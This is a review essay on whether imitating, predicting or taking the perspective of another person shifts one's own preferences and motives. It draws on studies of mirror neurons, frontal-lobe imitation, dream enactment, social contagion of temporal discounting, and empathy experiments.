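In 1998, Vittorio Gallese, one of the discoverers of mirror neurons, and Alvin Goldman suggested that these neurons were a primitive form of the ability to read minds by simulating them. Others later used mirror neurons to explain imitation, language and empathy.

Gregory Hickok, a neuroscientist of language, became the best-known critic of these claims. Many people who can no longer speak fluently after a stroke still follow what others say to them. If people understood actions by running them through their own motor systems, damage to those systems should destroy that understanding. People also understand actions they could never perform, such as a bird's flight. Hickok thinks mirror neurons help an animal choose its own response to what another is doing.

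Heyes and Caroline Catmur make a more limited criticism. They accept that the brain areas containing mirror neurons help people copy movements and tell one kind of grip from another, but find little evidence that these areas help people work out what someone else intends. They also argue that mirror neurons acquire their properties through ordinary learning, as when a baby repeatedly sees her own hand close while she closes it.

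Giacomo Rizzolatti, who led the group that discovered the cells, and the philosopher Corrado Sinigaglia reply that a person can recognise an action without using the motor system, but that mirroring also lets her understand it "from the inside", as something she could do herself. Defenders also point to neurons in the monkey's parietal lobe that respond differently to the same grasp depending on whether the experimenter is about to eat the food or put it in a container.

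That last finding suggests that some of these cells are sensitive to what an action is for. But a cell can respond to the purpose of a grasp without giving the monkey that purpose. The critics' evidence also makes mirror neurons weak support for the idea that people take on the aims of those they watch. Evidence about aims has to come from elsewhere, such as studies of the prefrontal cortex that compare the values people act on with those they only model in someone else.

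### Patients who copy the examiner

In 1983 the French neurologist François Lhermitte described patients with frontal lobe damage who picked up and used whatever objects he put in front of them, which he called utilisation behaviour. Some also copied the examiner's gestures without being asked, and he called this imitation behaviour. In *Human autonomy and the frontal lobes. Part II*, he followed two patients through ordinary settings, including a doctor's office, a garden and an apartment, and concluded that they depended too heavily on cues from their surroundings. A common explanation is that seeing a gesture or a familiar object prepares the matching action in everyone, and that the frontal lobes normally stop the action from being carried out.

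Lhermitte thought that imitation and utilisation behaviour were both frequent and reliable signs of frontal damage. De Renzi and colleagues (1996), in *Imitation and Utilization Behavior*, tested this on 78 patients with damage to one part of the brain. Imitation appeared in 39% of the 52 with frontal damage and in three of the other 26. Only two of the 78 showed utilisation behaviour. So imitation is fairly common after frontal damage, but utilisation behaviour is rare.

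*Executive and social-cognitive determinants of environmental dependency syndrome in behavioural frontotemporal dementia* (Flanagan, Lagarde and colleagues) reports on 32 people with a dementia that damages the frontal lobes and changes personality early on. A clinician clapped, slapped both thighs and gave a military salute, all without comment. Thirteen patients copied the gestures. When the clinician told them not to, five stopped for good, and eight stopped but soon began again.

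The eight who began again may have lost restraint, or they may have misunderstood what the doctor wanted. A patient who sees a doctor salute during an examination may reasonably think he is supposed to salute back. If dementia has made him worse at judging what other people intend, he may go on thinking so. Flanagan and colleagues found support for both explanations. Patients were more likely to imitate if they did badly on tests of mental flexibility and motor sequences, and also if they had trouble judging the intentions and feelings of characters in stories about social blunders. But with so few patients and so many test scores, the statistical model may fit this group better than it would fit another.

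Patients' accounts of their behaviour do not settle why they act. In *'Utilization behaviour' and its relation to lesions of the frontal lobes* (1983), Lhermitte wrote that for his patients the presentation of an object "implies the order to grasp and use" it. According to a later review, *Utilization Behavior*, patients notice no conflict between their actions and their intentions, and will claim that they wanted to do what they did. Lhermitte's description suggests obedience, while the review's suggests an ordinary wish. Patients may also make up the wish afterwards to explain what they see they have done.

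On either explanation, the patient has not taken on the examiner's motive. The clinician salutes in order to test a patient, and the patient who salutes back shows no sign of wanting to test anybody. If he is obeying what he takes to be an order, his motive is to cooperate. If his frontal lobes have failed to stop the movement, he may have had no motive until someone asked him for one. A person can therefore copy an action without adopting the motive behind it. Likewise, if a performer or an undercover officer uses a character's gestures after work, the gestures alone don't show that he has come to want what the character wants.

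### Acting out a dream

During rapid eye movement (REM) sleep, when vivid dreams are common, the muscles are normally almost paralysed, which stops people from acting out their dreams. People with REM sleep behaviour disorder lose much of this paralysis and may talk, laugh, reach for things, punch, kick or leave the bed as they act out a dream. *Rapid eye movement sleep behavior disorder as a model of early neurodegeneration* reports that injury is the most common reason they see a doctor, and that they often hurt their bed partners as well as themselves. Healthy people sometimes act out dreams too, but *A Neurologist's Guide to REM Sleep Behavior Disorder* explains that they usually do so while waking up, whereas people with the disorder stay in REM sleep.

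*Awake or Sleeping?* summarises evidence that these sleepers often describe defending themselves or people they love against hostile people or animals, and that the dreams they report closely match their movements on video. So a man who hits his wife in his sleep without wanting to hurt her may say afterwards that he was protecting her from an intruder.

People with REM sleep behavior disorder, who physically act out their dreams, do seem to have unusually violent ones. *Dream Recall Frequencies and Dream Content in Wilson's Disease* compared patients with and without the sleep disorder, all of whom had Wilson's disease, an inherited condition in which copper builds up in the body. Both groups kept dream diaries for two weeks, and a judge who did not know which group each dream came from rated its content. Patients with the sleep disorder reported more aggression and negative emotion. Violent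 dreams may also be easier to remember when the dreamer hits something while acting them out.

Unlike the patient who salutes, the dreamer has a motive, but it is his own wish to be safe or to protect his family, combined with a false belief about what is happening. He isn't simulating the attacker, and he takes the danger to be real, so the case can't show whether a simulated person's wishes would take effect along with the movements. The violence also doesn't appear to carry over into the day, since patients keep normal control of their behaviour while awake. *Dreaming in Parasomnias* (Fasiello, Scarpelli and colleagues, 2022) reports that the sleep disorder, when it occurs on its own, is often an early stage of a degenerative brain disease such as Parkinson's. Such a disease can alter a person's motives whatever he dreams about, so it would be hard to attribute any lasting changes in patients'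 character to their dreams.

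## Learning to predict another person's choices

Predicting a stranger's choices requires some understanding of his preferences, whereas a person can copy his gestures without wanting what he wants. In the human experiments closest to training a predictor, a participant guesses which of two options a stranger would take, finds out whether she was right, and improves with practice. Researchers also record her own choices before and after, so they can tell without asking her whether her preferences have changed.

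Most of these experiments involve a choice between less money now and more money later. Researchers call them delegated choice tasks because the participant chooses on the stranger's behalf.

### Twenty pounds now or thirty in two months

People differ greatly in how willing they are to wait for money, and a formula describes the difference: V = M/(1 + kD). M is the sum on offer, D is the delay in days, and V is what the offer is worth to the person today. The discount rate, k, is higher for impatient people. Money available immediately (D = 0) is worth its face value.

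Suppose Anna can have £20 now or £30 in 60 days, and her discount rate, k, is 0.005 per day. The £30 is worth 30/(1 + 0.3), or about £23.08, to her, so she waits. Her partner Ben has a k of 0.02. The same £30 is worth 30/(1 + 1.2), or about £13.64, to him, so he takes the £20. To predict Ben's choice correctly, Anna has to answer £20, although she would choose the £30 for herself.

Anna would choose as Ben does if her own k rose above about 0.0083, the value at which the two offers are worth the same to her. Researchers measure such changes on a logarithmic scale because people's discount rates differ by multiples. On the natural-log scale, the distance from Anna to Ben is ln(0.02/0.005), or 1.39, and the distance from Anna to the point where her choice changes is ln(0.0083/0.005), or 0.51. Her choice therefore changes once she has moved about 37% of the way to Ben. A smaller shift would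 change her choice only if the two offers were closer in value to her. If the later sum were £27, for example, her choice would change after she had moved 11% of the way.

### Values sorted by use

Nicolle, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2012), in *An Agent Independent Axis for Executed and Modeled Choice*, scanned people's brains while they made such choices for themselves and for a partner. They screened 87 people online and paired ten patient participants with ten impatient ones, so that partners would often disagree. Each participant learned the partner's preferences by trial and error before the scan. At the end, the participant received one of the options she had picked for herself, and her partner received one she had picked for him.

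The researchers focused on the medial prefrontal cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. Earlier work had linked its lower part to a person's own values and its upper part to thinking about other people. Nicolle and colleagues instead found that the lower part tracked the values guiding the participant's current choice, whether her own or her partner's, while the upper part tracked the values that had no bearing on that choice. When participants switched from choosing for themselves to choosing for their partner, the two regions swapped whose values they tracked.

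Activity followed a clear gradient from choices people executed to choices they only modelled (t = 6.28), but not from self to other (t = −1.06). A t statistic compares the size of an effect with the uncertainty about it, and values beyond about 2 usually count as significant. The two gradients also differed significantly when compared directly.

Researchers dispute whether people use the same mechanism for real and imagined decisions. The same brain region handled a participant's own values and her partner's, which favours a single mechanism. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a scanner averages over many neurons, so separate groups of cells lying side by side could look like one. The finding also suggests that this region doesn't sort preferences by whose they are. Participants always knew whom they were choosing for, so if decoupling depends on a label such as "his, not mine", the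 label may be elsewhere in the brain.

### The partner's patience rubs off

Three years later, Garvert, Moutoussis and colleagues (2015), in *Learning-Induced Plasticity in Medial Prefrontal Cortex Predicts Preference Malleability*, tested whether learning a partner's preferences changes a person's own. Their 27 participants first made 100 choices for themselves. They then chose for a partner whom they believed to be in the next room, with feedback after every choice, until they were right 85% of the time or had made 60 choices. Finally, they alternated between blocks of ten choices for themselves and ten for the partner. The partner did not exist, and a computer generated his choices, with a little randomness, from a discount rate well above or well below the participant's own.

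Garvert and colleagues measured the shift as a fraction of the distance between the participant's discount rate and the partner's on a log scale. On this measure, Anna's choice would flip at 0.37. They excluded extreme values and participants who had judged the partner to be much like themselves, apparently leaving 22 people. On average, their discount rates moved towards the partner's (t = 3.06, p = 0.006). If there were no real effect, a result at least this strong would occur about six times in a thousand.

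The partner's preferences seem to have affected the participants' own, but the participants' estimates of the partner did not drift towards their own preferences. This is the reverse of the egocentric errors that dominate the debate about simulation. The change was fairly modest, however. A participant like Anna would have come to weigh delay a little more as Ben does, but she would still want the money for herself and would not have taken up any of his projects.

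Participants shifted in much the same way when they knew they were choosing for a computer (t = 3.89, p < 0.001), which suggests that the shift does not depend on wanting to fit in with another person.

### Learning a line instead of a person

Participants might also have shifted out of a habit of picking the later or the sooner option. Garvert and colleagues tested this by turning the same choices into a geometric problem.

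Under the discount formula, an offer is worth waiting for if the later sum divided by the sooner one is greater than 1 + kD, where D is the delay. On a graph of this ratio against the delay, the threshold is a straight line with slope k, and a person waits for any offer above her line. At 60 days, Anna's line is at 1.3 and Ben's is at 2.2. The offer of £30 against £20 has a ratio of 1.5, which falls between them, so Anna would wait for the £30 and Ben would take the £20.

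In the control experiment, participants saw each offer as a dot on such a graph and used feedback to learn where an invisible line ran. They could learn to sort the offers as a partner would without considering how anyone feels about waiting for money. This time their own discount rates did not shift significantly (t = 0.61, p = 0.55).

The result bears on the contrast between simulation theory and theory-theory because it comes close to comparing the two methods on one problem. Someone who learns the line can predict correctly from a rule, much as theory-theory supposes, although the rule is about dots rather than minds. Someone who learns the partner's preferences may use her own decision-making to work out what the partner would choose. If only the second learner changes, the effect of prediction on the predictor depends on the method she uses.

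The evidence for that conclusion is weak, though. In their main text, Garvert and colleagues compare a significant shift with a non-significant one without testing whether the two differed. With about 22 people in one analysis and 25 in the other, the true difference could be large or close to zero.

The geometric version removed the sums of money and the waiting times as well as the simulation, so participants couldn't pick up a new standard of comparison. After dozens of choices for Ben, Anna might have noticed that he won't wait two months unless the money more than doubles, and then judged her own offers against that. Her choices would then have changed because she had learned a rule about Ben, even if she never simulated him. A better control would give participants such a rule in words and have them apply it to real sums and delays.

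### What moved in the brain

Garvert and colleagues also scanned a second group of 27. These participants learned one partner's preferences before the scan and another's during it, with the two partners on opposite sides of the participant's own starting point. Participants' own preferences moved towards the first partner's and then, in the scanner, towards the second's. Their estimates of the first partner's preferences also moved towards the second's, so learning about a new person may have changed how participants weighed delay for everyone.

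The brain measure relies on a region usually responding less when the same neurons are active twice in a row. If Anna's brain responds less to judging an offer for herself right after she has judged one for Ben, she is probably using some of the same neurons for both. In the medial prefrontal cortex, this overlap between self and new partner grew during the experiment, and it tended to grow more in people whose own discount rates shifted more (r = 0.54, p = 0.007). The growth in overlap correlated less with changes in people's estimates of the first partner (r = 0.15), but the difference between the two correlations was not significant.

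The shift was also larger in people whose striatum, a deep brain structure that helps people learn from rewards, responded more strongly when the partner's choice differed from what they would have chosen (r = 0.50). When the researchers instead measured how far the partner's choices departed from the participant's predictions, they found no significant activity anywhere in the brain. Machine predictors, by contrast, learn from errors in their predictions. The striatal response did not survive correction for the number of brain areas tested, so it is weak evidence.

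### Finding out what to want

*How People Use Social Information to Find out What to Want* (Moutoussis, Dolan and Dayan, 2016) offered a rival explanation. Few people know exactly how much a delay of two months should matter to them. If Anna is unsure, the choices of someone like her are evidence about what would suit her, so she can reasonably take them into account.

In their model, Anna is uncertain about her own discount rate, and her beliefs about its logarithm follow a normal distribution with standard deviation u. She assumes that she and Ben belong to a group whose log discount rates vary around an unknown average with standard deviation σ. Once she knows Ben's preferences well, her estimate of her own log rate should move towards his by a fraction u²/(u² + 2σ²) of the gap between them. It moves further if she is less sure of her own preferences (a larger u) or thinks that members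 of the group are more alike (a smaller σ). With values near the averages in the study, 1.2 for u and 1.13 for σ, it would move a little over a third of the way, almost enough to make her take the £20.

Moutoussis and colleagues tested this on 738 people aged 14 to 24, with simulated partners whose discount rates were about ten times higher or lower than the participant's. The great majority shifted towards their partner's rate without passing it, and people with more uncertain preferences shifted further (a partial correlation of 0.61). That correlation somewhat overstates the support for the model, because the researchers estimated uncertainty from all of a person's choices, including those after the shift.

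The design may also have exaggerated the shift. In two-thirds of cases, the researchers made the partner differ from the participant in the direction of the expected population average. A participant who looked unusually patient at first, partly by chance, would tend to look more ordinary when measured again, and so would seem to have moved towards such a partner.

On this account, Anna doesn't need to simulate Ben. She could revise her preferences in the same way by reading a table of his choices. The geometric control fits this account, since people can't learn what others want from a line on a graph. The computer partner fits less well, because a program's choices seem poor evidence about how long a person should wait for money.

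Reiter, Moutoussis and colleagues (2021), in *Preference uncertainty accounts for developmental effects on susceptibility to peer influence*, followed people from the same project for about a year and a half. Older participants shifted slightly less than younger ones (r = −0.10), and the same people shifted less as they grew older. They also became surer of their own preferences, which statistically accounted for the difference between age groups. Reiter and colleagues acknowledge that people may instead become surer because others influence them less. They also note that the effects were smaller than they had expected from earlier, smaller studies.

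### Patient partners have more influence

The shift towards patient partners has replicated more reliably than the shift towards impulsive ones. Thomas, Lockwood and colleagues (2021), in *Contagion of Temporal Discounting Value Preferences in Neurotypical and Autistic Adults*, gave each participant one partner of each kind. Participants moved towards the patient partner in a sample of 48 and again in a sample of 98, though the effect was smaller the second time. They moved towards the impulsive partner in the first sample, but only just significantly (p = 0.046), and did not shift significantly in the second (p = 0.32).

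Thomas and colleagues expected autistic adults to shift less, but the 12 they tested shifted about as much as 12 matched controls. Groups this small could hide a real difference. The researchers also asked people in the larger sample whether they had believed the partners were real. Only 40% of those who answered said yes, and they did not shift significantly more than the rest. Like the result with the computer partner, this counts somewhat against the idea that people treat a partner's choices as evidence about themselves.

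Age matters later in life too. *Older adults are relatively more susceptible to impulsive social influence than young adults* (Su, Garvert and colleagues, 2024) compared 76 people aged 18 to 36 with 78 aged 60 to 80. Both groups moved towards patient partners, but only the older group moved towards impulsive ones. The older participants predicted their partners about as accurately as the younger ones and started out no more impulsive, so neither factor explains the difference. Older participants who reported more emotional empathy moved further towards impulsive partners (r = 0.29), but the younger group showed no such link.

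Suzuki and colleagues reported in 2016 that preferences about risk can shift too. In *Distinct patterns of social contagion under risk and ambiguity*, Pan, Mi and colleagues (2026) had 40 people watch others choose between a sure sum and a gamble with known odds, and 56 watch choices where part of the odds was hidden. In both experiments, participants' preferences moved towards those of the people they watched. When the odds were known, they moved further towards cautious people than towards adventurous ones, but with hidden odds there was no reliable difference. The team found the same pattern when they repeated both experiments with 123 new participants, after publicly registering their plans. Pan's study is valuable support because it shares no authors with Garvert's, unlike most of the follow-up work on delay.

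Pan and colleagues repeated the experiment with real people's recorded choices instead of simulated ones. After each block, they also asked participants whether they had been choosing, watching or predicting. More than 99% of the answers were correct, so participants had not simply lost track of whose choices they were making.

The lean towards patience and caution suggests that people are partly judging whom to follow. If simulating a partner were enough to change a participant's preferences, impulsive or risk-taking partners should have about as much influence as patient or cautious ones. Participants in Su's study of ageing felt more similar to patient partners than to impulsive ones, and the inference model predicts that people will give more weight to those they think resemble them. Some participants may also have wanted to look sensible to the experimenter.

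It is also unclear how much predicting contributes to the shift in preferences. Pan's participants mostly watched, and they received no feedback on the few predictions they made. Gilman, Curran and colleagues (2014), in *Impulsive Social Influence Increases Impulsive Choices on a Temporal Discounting Task*, found that 51 young adults took the smaller, sooner sum more often after seeing impulsive choices by their peers than after seeing patient ones. In Pan's experiments and in Su's study of ageing, people who predicted more accurately did not shift further, and Thomas and colleagues found a link between accuracy and shift in only one of four comparisons. Watching may be enough to cause the shift, but good predictors may also be better at keeping the two sets of preferences apart, which would hide an effect of simulation. Pan and colleagues also excluded poor predictors, which makes a link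 harder to detect.

### When the upper region is damaged

In *Dorsomedial and ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions differentially impact social influence*, Su, Garvert and colleagues (2025) tested 33 people with damage to the medial prefrontal cortex, 17 with damage elsewhere in the brain and 71 with no brain damage. Those with medial prefrontal damage shifted further towards impulsive partners than healthy people did. Mapping the injuries linked this larger shift to damage in the upper part of the medial prefrontal cortex, where Nicolle and colleagues had found the values that people model but don't act on. If that part produced the shifts, damage to it should have made them smaller.

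Su and colleagues suggest that this region helps keep one's own preferences separate from those one simulates for someone else. If so, losing it would let a partner's preferences affect one's own. The region's exact location is uncertain. The map drew on only 26 patients, and when the researchers added patients with damage elsewhere, the matching area shrank from 282 points in the scan to one.

Results from the same patients suggest that uncertainty about one's own preferences doesn't explain the whole shift. Those with medial prefrontal damage were about as sure of their preferences as healthy people, yet they shifted further towards impulsive partners. Patients with damage elsewhere were much less sure but shifted less than the medial prefrontal group. Uncertainty may explain why teenagers shift more than young adults, while a failure to distinguish self from other may explain the effect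 of the injury.

### Minutes, not months

In Garvert's first experiment, participants alternated between predicting a partner's choices and making their own, so the shift in their own choices may have lasted only as long as the prediction task. In later versions, Thomas and Su had participants finish predicting one partner before making 30 or 50 choices for themselves. These choices still showed a shift, so the effect briefly outlasted the prediction task.

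The shift also seems easy to undo, since Garvert's scanned participants moved one way with the first partner and then back the other way with the second. Reiter and colleagues brought people back to the laboratory after about 18 months, and some of them after six months as well, but tested how far a new partner would shift their preferences, not whether they had kept the old partner's. None of these experiments measured whether a shift lasted after participants left the laboratory.

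## Taking another person's perspective

Participants in the experiments on predicting a partner's choices could work out the answers however they liked, but in experiments on perspective-taking, researchers tell participants what to imagine. Participants hear or read about someone in trouble, often in what they believe is a radio interview. The researchers ask some to concentrate on how that person feels ("imagine-other"), others to think about how they themselves would feel in the same situation ("imagine-self"), and a third group to stay detached ("remain-objective"). Everyone then rates how sympathetic, tender or compassionate they feel, and the researchers combine the ratings into a score for empathic concern.

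The imagine-self instruction is the closest to mental simulation because it asks people to imagine themselves in someone else's situation and see how they react. People can follow the imagine-other instruction in the same way, or by relying on what they know about how people usually feel. *Emotion regulation of others' positive and negative emotions* summarises a 1997 experiment in which Daniel Batson and colleagues compared these two instructions with an instruction to stay detached. Both kinds of imagining were associated with more empathy than staying detached, but only imagining oneself in the situation made people feel more personal distress.

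### Seeing oneself in someone else

Self-other merging is overlap between how a person represents herself and how she represents someone else. In *Effect of perspective taking on the cognitive representation of persons* (Davis, Conklin and colleagues, 1996), participants first said which traits described them and later which described a stranger. Those who took the stranger's perspective attributed more of their own traits to the stranger, mainly the flattering ones. Liking the stranger did not explain this, and the effect mostly persisted when participants had a distracting second task.

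Galinsky and Moskowitz (2000), in *Perspective-taking*, found that the merging can extend to a whole group. They had 82 students rate themselves on 90 traits, using a seven-point scale, and then write about a day in the life of an old man in a photograph. A third were told to write "as if you were that person", a third were told to avoid stereotypes, and the rest were given no special instructions. About 15 minutes later, in what they thought was a separate study, the students rated the elderly on the same traits. The average gap between a student's self-ratings and ratings of the elderly was 1.66 points for the perspective-takers, 1.86 for those avoiding stereotypes and 1.91 for the rest. The perspective-takers' gap was smaller than the others' by roughly 0.6 standard deviations.

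In both studies, participants described themselves first, so the merging was in how they saw the other person. This is a form of egocentric error, and it doesn't show that the students became any more like the old man.

In 2008, Adam Galinsky and two colleagues reported a change in the opposite direction. People who took the perspective of a professor or a cheerleader described themselves as more like the stereotype, and those who took the professor's perspective did better on an analytic task than those who took the cheerleader's. The effect on performance resembles those reported in social priming experiments, which have often failed to replicate. In 2018, dozens of laboratories jointly found that thinking about professors did not help people answer general-knowledge questions. That project did not test perspective-taking, but it is a reason to be wary of the performance result.

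### Changed memories of oneself

In *Simulating Other People Changes the Self*, Meyer, Zhao and Tamir (2019) asked people about themselves before and after they imagined someone else. Suppose Maria recalls receiving good news and rates how she felt at 80 out of 100. She then estimates that her friend Jo would have felt 90. If she rates her own memory again at 82, the gap between her rating and her estimate for Jo has shrunk from 10 points to 8.

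In the first of eight studies, 185 people rated 42 memories in this way, imagining a similar friend in a third of the situations and "the average American" in another third. The average gap shrank by about 1.5 points overall, by 2 points for the friend and by 0.9 for the average American. Other studies found the same for personality traits, physical traits and the wording of written memories. Two more tested whether the change lasted a day. *Simulation induces durable, extensive changes to self-knowledge* (Rubin-McGregor, Zhao and Tamir, 2022) repeated the experiment on memories with delays of up to two days.

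The table gives the effect size as partial eta squared (ηp²), the share of variation explained by the change from before to after, once other effects are set aside. ηp² can be large even for a tiny shift if most people shift the same way.

| Study | What people rated | People | Delay | Gap before and after | ηp² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meyer and colleagues | Memories | 185 | None | 17.1, 15.7 | 0.21 |
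| | Personality | 180 | None | 17.6, 16.0 | 0.24 |
| | Physical traits | 201 | None | 28.3, 26.8 | 0.20 |
| | Memories | 136 | One day | 13.7, 13.0 | 0.04 |
| | Memories | 256 | One day | 11.6, 12.3 | 0.05 |
| Rubin-McGregor and colleagues | Memories | 184 | None | 12.7, 10.9 | 0.28 |
| | Memories | 152 | One day | 13.2, 12.6 | 0.06 |
| | Memories | 373 | Two days | 12.8, 12.5 | 0.01 |

The immediate effect has replicated well, but it fades quickly, and after two days only about a third of a point remained. Meyer and colleagues describe one of the one-day results as a move towards the other person, but the averages they print show the gap growing. They may have swapped the two averages.

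It is less clear that simulation causes the change. In the study of physical traits, participants' ratings of themselves also moved slightly towards their ratings of the Empire State Building, which has no mind to simulate. Meyer and colleagues suggest that the design kept participants thinking about themselves while they rated the building. A more mundane possibility is that people give steadier, less extreme answers the second time, which would move their self-ratings slightly closer to almost any target.

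Meyer and colleagues tested whether participants were just sticking close to the last number they had given. In another study, 168 participants estimated a stranger's feelings for half the situations and copied down an answer the stranger had supposedly given for the other half. The gap shrank from 10.5 to 8.9 points when they made the estimate and grew to 11.5 when they copied it. But the researchers had invented the copied answers by moving a certain distance up or down from each participant's first ratings. Random variation in the second ratings would tend to widen the gap, so the difference between the two conditions probably overstates what simulation adds.

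*Simulation Requires Activation of Self-Knowledge to Change Self-Concept* (Schneider, Rubin-McGregor and colleagues, 2024) argues that simulating another person changes people more when they draw more on self-knowledge. In its studies, people changed more after simulating someone similar to themselves. Some of Meyer's studies found the same, but Rubin-McGregor's studies of memories did not. Older adults, who are less likely to draw on self-knowledge when they think about others, changed less. Diana Tamir is an author of all three papers, so these are not independent replications.

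The result for older adults contrasts with work on patience and impulsiveness, in which Su and colleagues found that older people's choices, but not younger people's, moved towards those of impulsive partners. If older people's preferences shift at least as easily as younger people's while their self-descriptions shift less, then a change in self-description is a poor guide to a change in motive. Participants in Meyer's studies described what they were like and how they had once felt, but they made no choices that could show whether they wanted anything new.

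Simulating another person does seem to shift the simulator's feelings momentarily toward that person's. In *Self-Regulation via neural simulation*, Gilead, Boccagno and colleagues had people predict the emotional reactions of two others, one more prone to negative feelings. The predictors' own reactions came to resemble those they attributed to the person they were simulating.

### Concern or oneness

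Batson thinks that taking a suffering person's perspective produces concern for that person, and that this concern is a genuinely altruistic motive. His main argument is that someone who helps only to relieve her own distress would leave if she could. In 1981, his team had students watch a woman called Elaine, who seemed to be receiving electric shocks, and offered them the chance to take her place. When students were free to leave, most of those who felt little concern for her declined, but most of those who felt more concern volunteered.

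Robert Cialdini offered a different explanation, called oneness. If a helper sees part of herself in the other person, helping him is partly a way of helping herself. In 1997, Cialdini and colleagues asked students how much they would do for a near-stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative in need. Students who felt more concern offered more help, but this link disappeared once the researchers accounted for how much the students felt at one with the person. Batson's group replied with experiments on strangers in which oneness did not explain why concerned people helped. In 2002, a team that included Cialdini used the standard instructions and again found that concern did not predict helping after accounting for oneness and negative feelings.

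The dispute has never been settled. Cialdini's first experiments varied how close people were, and closeness brings obligations and habits of helping as well as oneness, while Batson's results depend on measuring merging well. Myers notes in *Self-other overlap and its relationship to perspective taking* that studies of whether merging explains the effects of perspective-taking have given mixed results, perhaps because the scales measure different things.

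Batson holds that the helper still regards the other person as separate, while Cialdini holds that the distinction between "his" and "mine" has weakened. Which of them is right affects how easily one person could pick up another's motives, because decoupling depends on that distinction.

Even so, neither account involves the helper adopting the other person's goals. Being concerned for someone means wanting things to go well for him, which can differ from wanting what he wants. A woman who feels for a friend in heroin withdrawal may flush away the drug he is begging for. In *Empathy affects tradeoffs between life's quality and duration*, participants who took a close perspective on a suffering person reported 0.30 standard deviations more empathy than those who imagined the events from a distance, and 0.29 standard deviations less desire to save the person's life. They apparently cared more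 about ending the suffering, which is a judgement about the person's good that may not match what that person wants.

Batson's later experiments suggest that imagining oneself in another's position may not even make people concerned enough to act. According to the same summary in *Emotion regulation of others' positive and negative emotions*, participants chose whether they or another person would get the more desirable of two tasks. Those who imagined the other's feelings behaved less selfishly, but those who imagined themselves in the other's place behaved no better than people who had imagined neither.

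A stronger test is whether people pick up attitudes they would normally reject. In an experiment with 102 participants, some wrote about a day in a racist man's life from his perspective, while others described his day from outside or wrote about their own. Taking his perspective did not raise racism on average. Among those who took it, people who saw more overlap between themselves and the man scored higher on explicit racism, but they may have resembled him more to begin with.

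### Which instruction does the work

Most of these experiments compared people who imagined someone's feelings with people who tried to stay detached. A difference between the groups could mean that imagining increases concern or that staying detached reduces it. McAuliffe, Carter and colleagues (2020), in *Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?*, separated these effects by collecting 177 comparisons from 85 papers, including some in which a group received no instructions. They expressed each difference in standard deviations.

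| Comparison | Number | Difference in concern |
|---|---|---|
| Imagine-other against remain-objective | 107 | 0.68 |
| Imagine-self against remain-objective | 17 | 0.56 |
| No instructions against remain-objective | 13 | 0.45 |
| Imagine-other against no instructions | 18 | 0.08 |

The last difference was not significant. People who receive no instructions feel almost as much concern as those told to imagine the victim's feelings, and most of the effect comes from telling people to stay detached. A 2018 experiment with a preregistered analysis supports this. Participants without instructions averaged 5.67 out of 7 for concern, and those trying to stay detached averaged 5.07.

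The first figure in the table is probably too high. Of the 107 comparisons behind it, 84% were statistically significant, which is more than studies of that size should produce. Methods that correct for unpublished null results give estimates from 0.05 to 0.67. McAuliffe and colleagues doubt that the true effect is zero, because staying detached also reduced concern in the smaller sets of studies, which show less sign of bias.

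So the classic experiments provide little evidence of what deliberate simulation adds. People may simulate a victim without being asked, or they may feel concern without simulating at all. The results show that people can reduce their reaction on purpose, though participants in the 2018 paper who stayed detached still reported a fair amount of concern. Galinsky and Moskowitz avoided the problem of the classic experiments in their study of the old man by comparing perspective-takers with students who had no special instructions.

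### Modelling an opponent

A chess player who imagines the board from the opponent's side still wants to win. Negotiators can likewise consider the other side's view while pursuing their own interests. In 2008, Galinsky and three colleagues asked some negotiators to think about what the other side was thinking, asked others to think about what the other side was feeling, and gave a third group neither instruction. In one exercise, the buyer of a petrol station could not pay the seller's lowest price, so the two could agree only by discovering interests beyond the price, such as the seller's need for a job later. Negotiators who considered the other side's thoughts were more likely to reach a deal than those with neither instruction. In a negotiation over several issues, they also secured more for themselves. Considering feelings helped less and sometimes cost the negotiator money. In 2013,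 some of the same researchers reported a similar advantage for perspective-takers in a war game.

These negotiators worked out what their opponents wanted and used that knowledge to get what they wanted. If they had come to strongly share their opponents' wishes, they should have conceded more. A small effect of this kind could still have gone unnoticed, because the gains from knowing what their opponents wanted would have made up for the extra concessions.

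Perspective-taking can even make people more selfish. Nicholas Epley, Eugene Caruso and Max Bazerman (2006) had participants divide limited resources, such as a stock of fish, among competing groups. Those who considered the other groups' points of view said a smaller share would be fair for their own group, but then took more. People who imagine their rivals' thoughts expect them to be greedy and take more to protect themselves, which Epley and colleagues call reactive egoism. The effect was weaker when the groups were cooperating. In 2013, a team including Galinsky found that taking a competitor's perspective made people more willing to behave unethically.

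People who take more fish after imagining a greedy rival take them for their own side, so they haven't adopted the rival's wish to have the fish himself. At most, they have picked up his readiness to grab. The experiments can't fully rule this out, because people in a cooperative setting would imagine less greed and so have less of it to pick up.

### What someone else can see

Other people's viewpoints can also interfere with a task when participants aren't asked to consider them. In 2010, Dana Samson and colleagues showed people a picture of a room with discs on the walls and a human figure facing one side. Participants had to say how many discs they themselves could see. They were slower when the figure faced only some of the discs, though the figure was irrelevant to the question. The researchers concluded that people quickly work out what others can see, without meaning to.

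Many laboratories have found the same slowing, but researchers dispute its cause. Cecilia Heyes and others think the figure merely directs attention to one side of the room, and in 2014 her group showed that an arrow has much the same effect. Researchers then blocked the figure's view. In one experiment, the interference disappeared when the figure wore goggles that participants believed to be opaque, which supports Samson's explanation. But in experiments with other goggles and with barriers, interference occurred even when the figure could not see the discs.

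*Implicit intervention approach for empathy* cites a study in which people with more empathic concern showed more of this interference, though this is only a correlation. On either explanation, the figure slows people down as they answer their own question, much as the hand on the screen slowed people who were lifting a finger, but it doesn't change what they are trying to do.

### Whether it improves prediction

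Telling people to take another person's perspective does not seem to make them better at predicting that person, so any carry-over is probably not a side effect of greater accuracy. In 2018, Tal Eyal, Mary Steffel and Epley reported 25 experiments on whether the instruction helps. Participants tried to judge emotions from faces, tell real smiles from fake ones, detect lies and predict their spouses' preferences. Most people expected perspective-taking to help, but it had no consistent benefit and slightly reduced accuracy overall. It did make people less egocentric, but what they relied on instead was no more accurate.

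Related studies by other teams fit this result. In *Comparing two types of perspective taking as strategies for detecting distress*, clinicians judged the thoughts and feelings of parents whose children had cancer. Those who imagined themselves in the parent's place were about as accurate as those who imagined the parent's feelings, but clinicians who concentrated more on their own feelings tended to be less accurate. *Different faces of empathy* (Israelashvili, Sauter and Fischer, 2020) reports that feeling similar to someone because of a similar experience makes people worse at recognising that person's negative emotions.

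In Eyal's final experiment, talking to the other person improved accuracy, but imagining that person's perspective did not. This may explain why the negotiators did better. They could ask questions and watch how the other side responded, while someone who only imagines a stranger's reaction can use only what she already knows.

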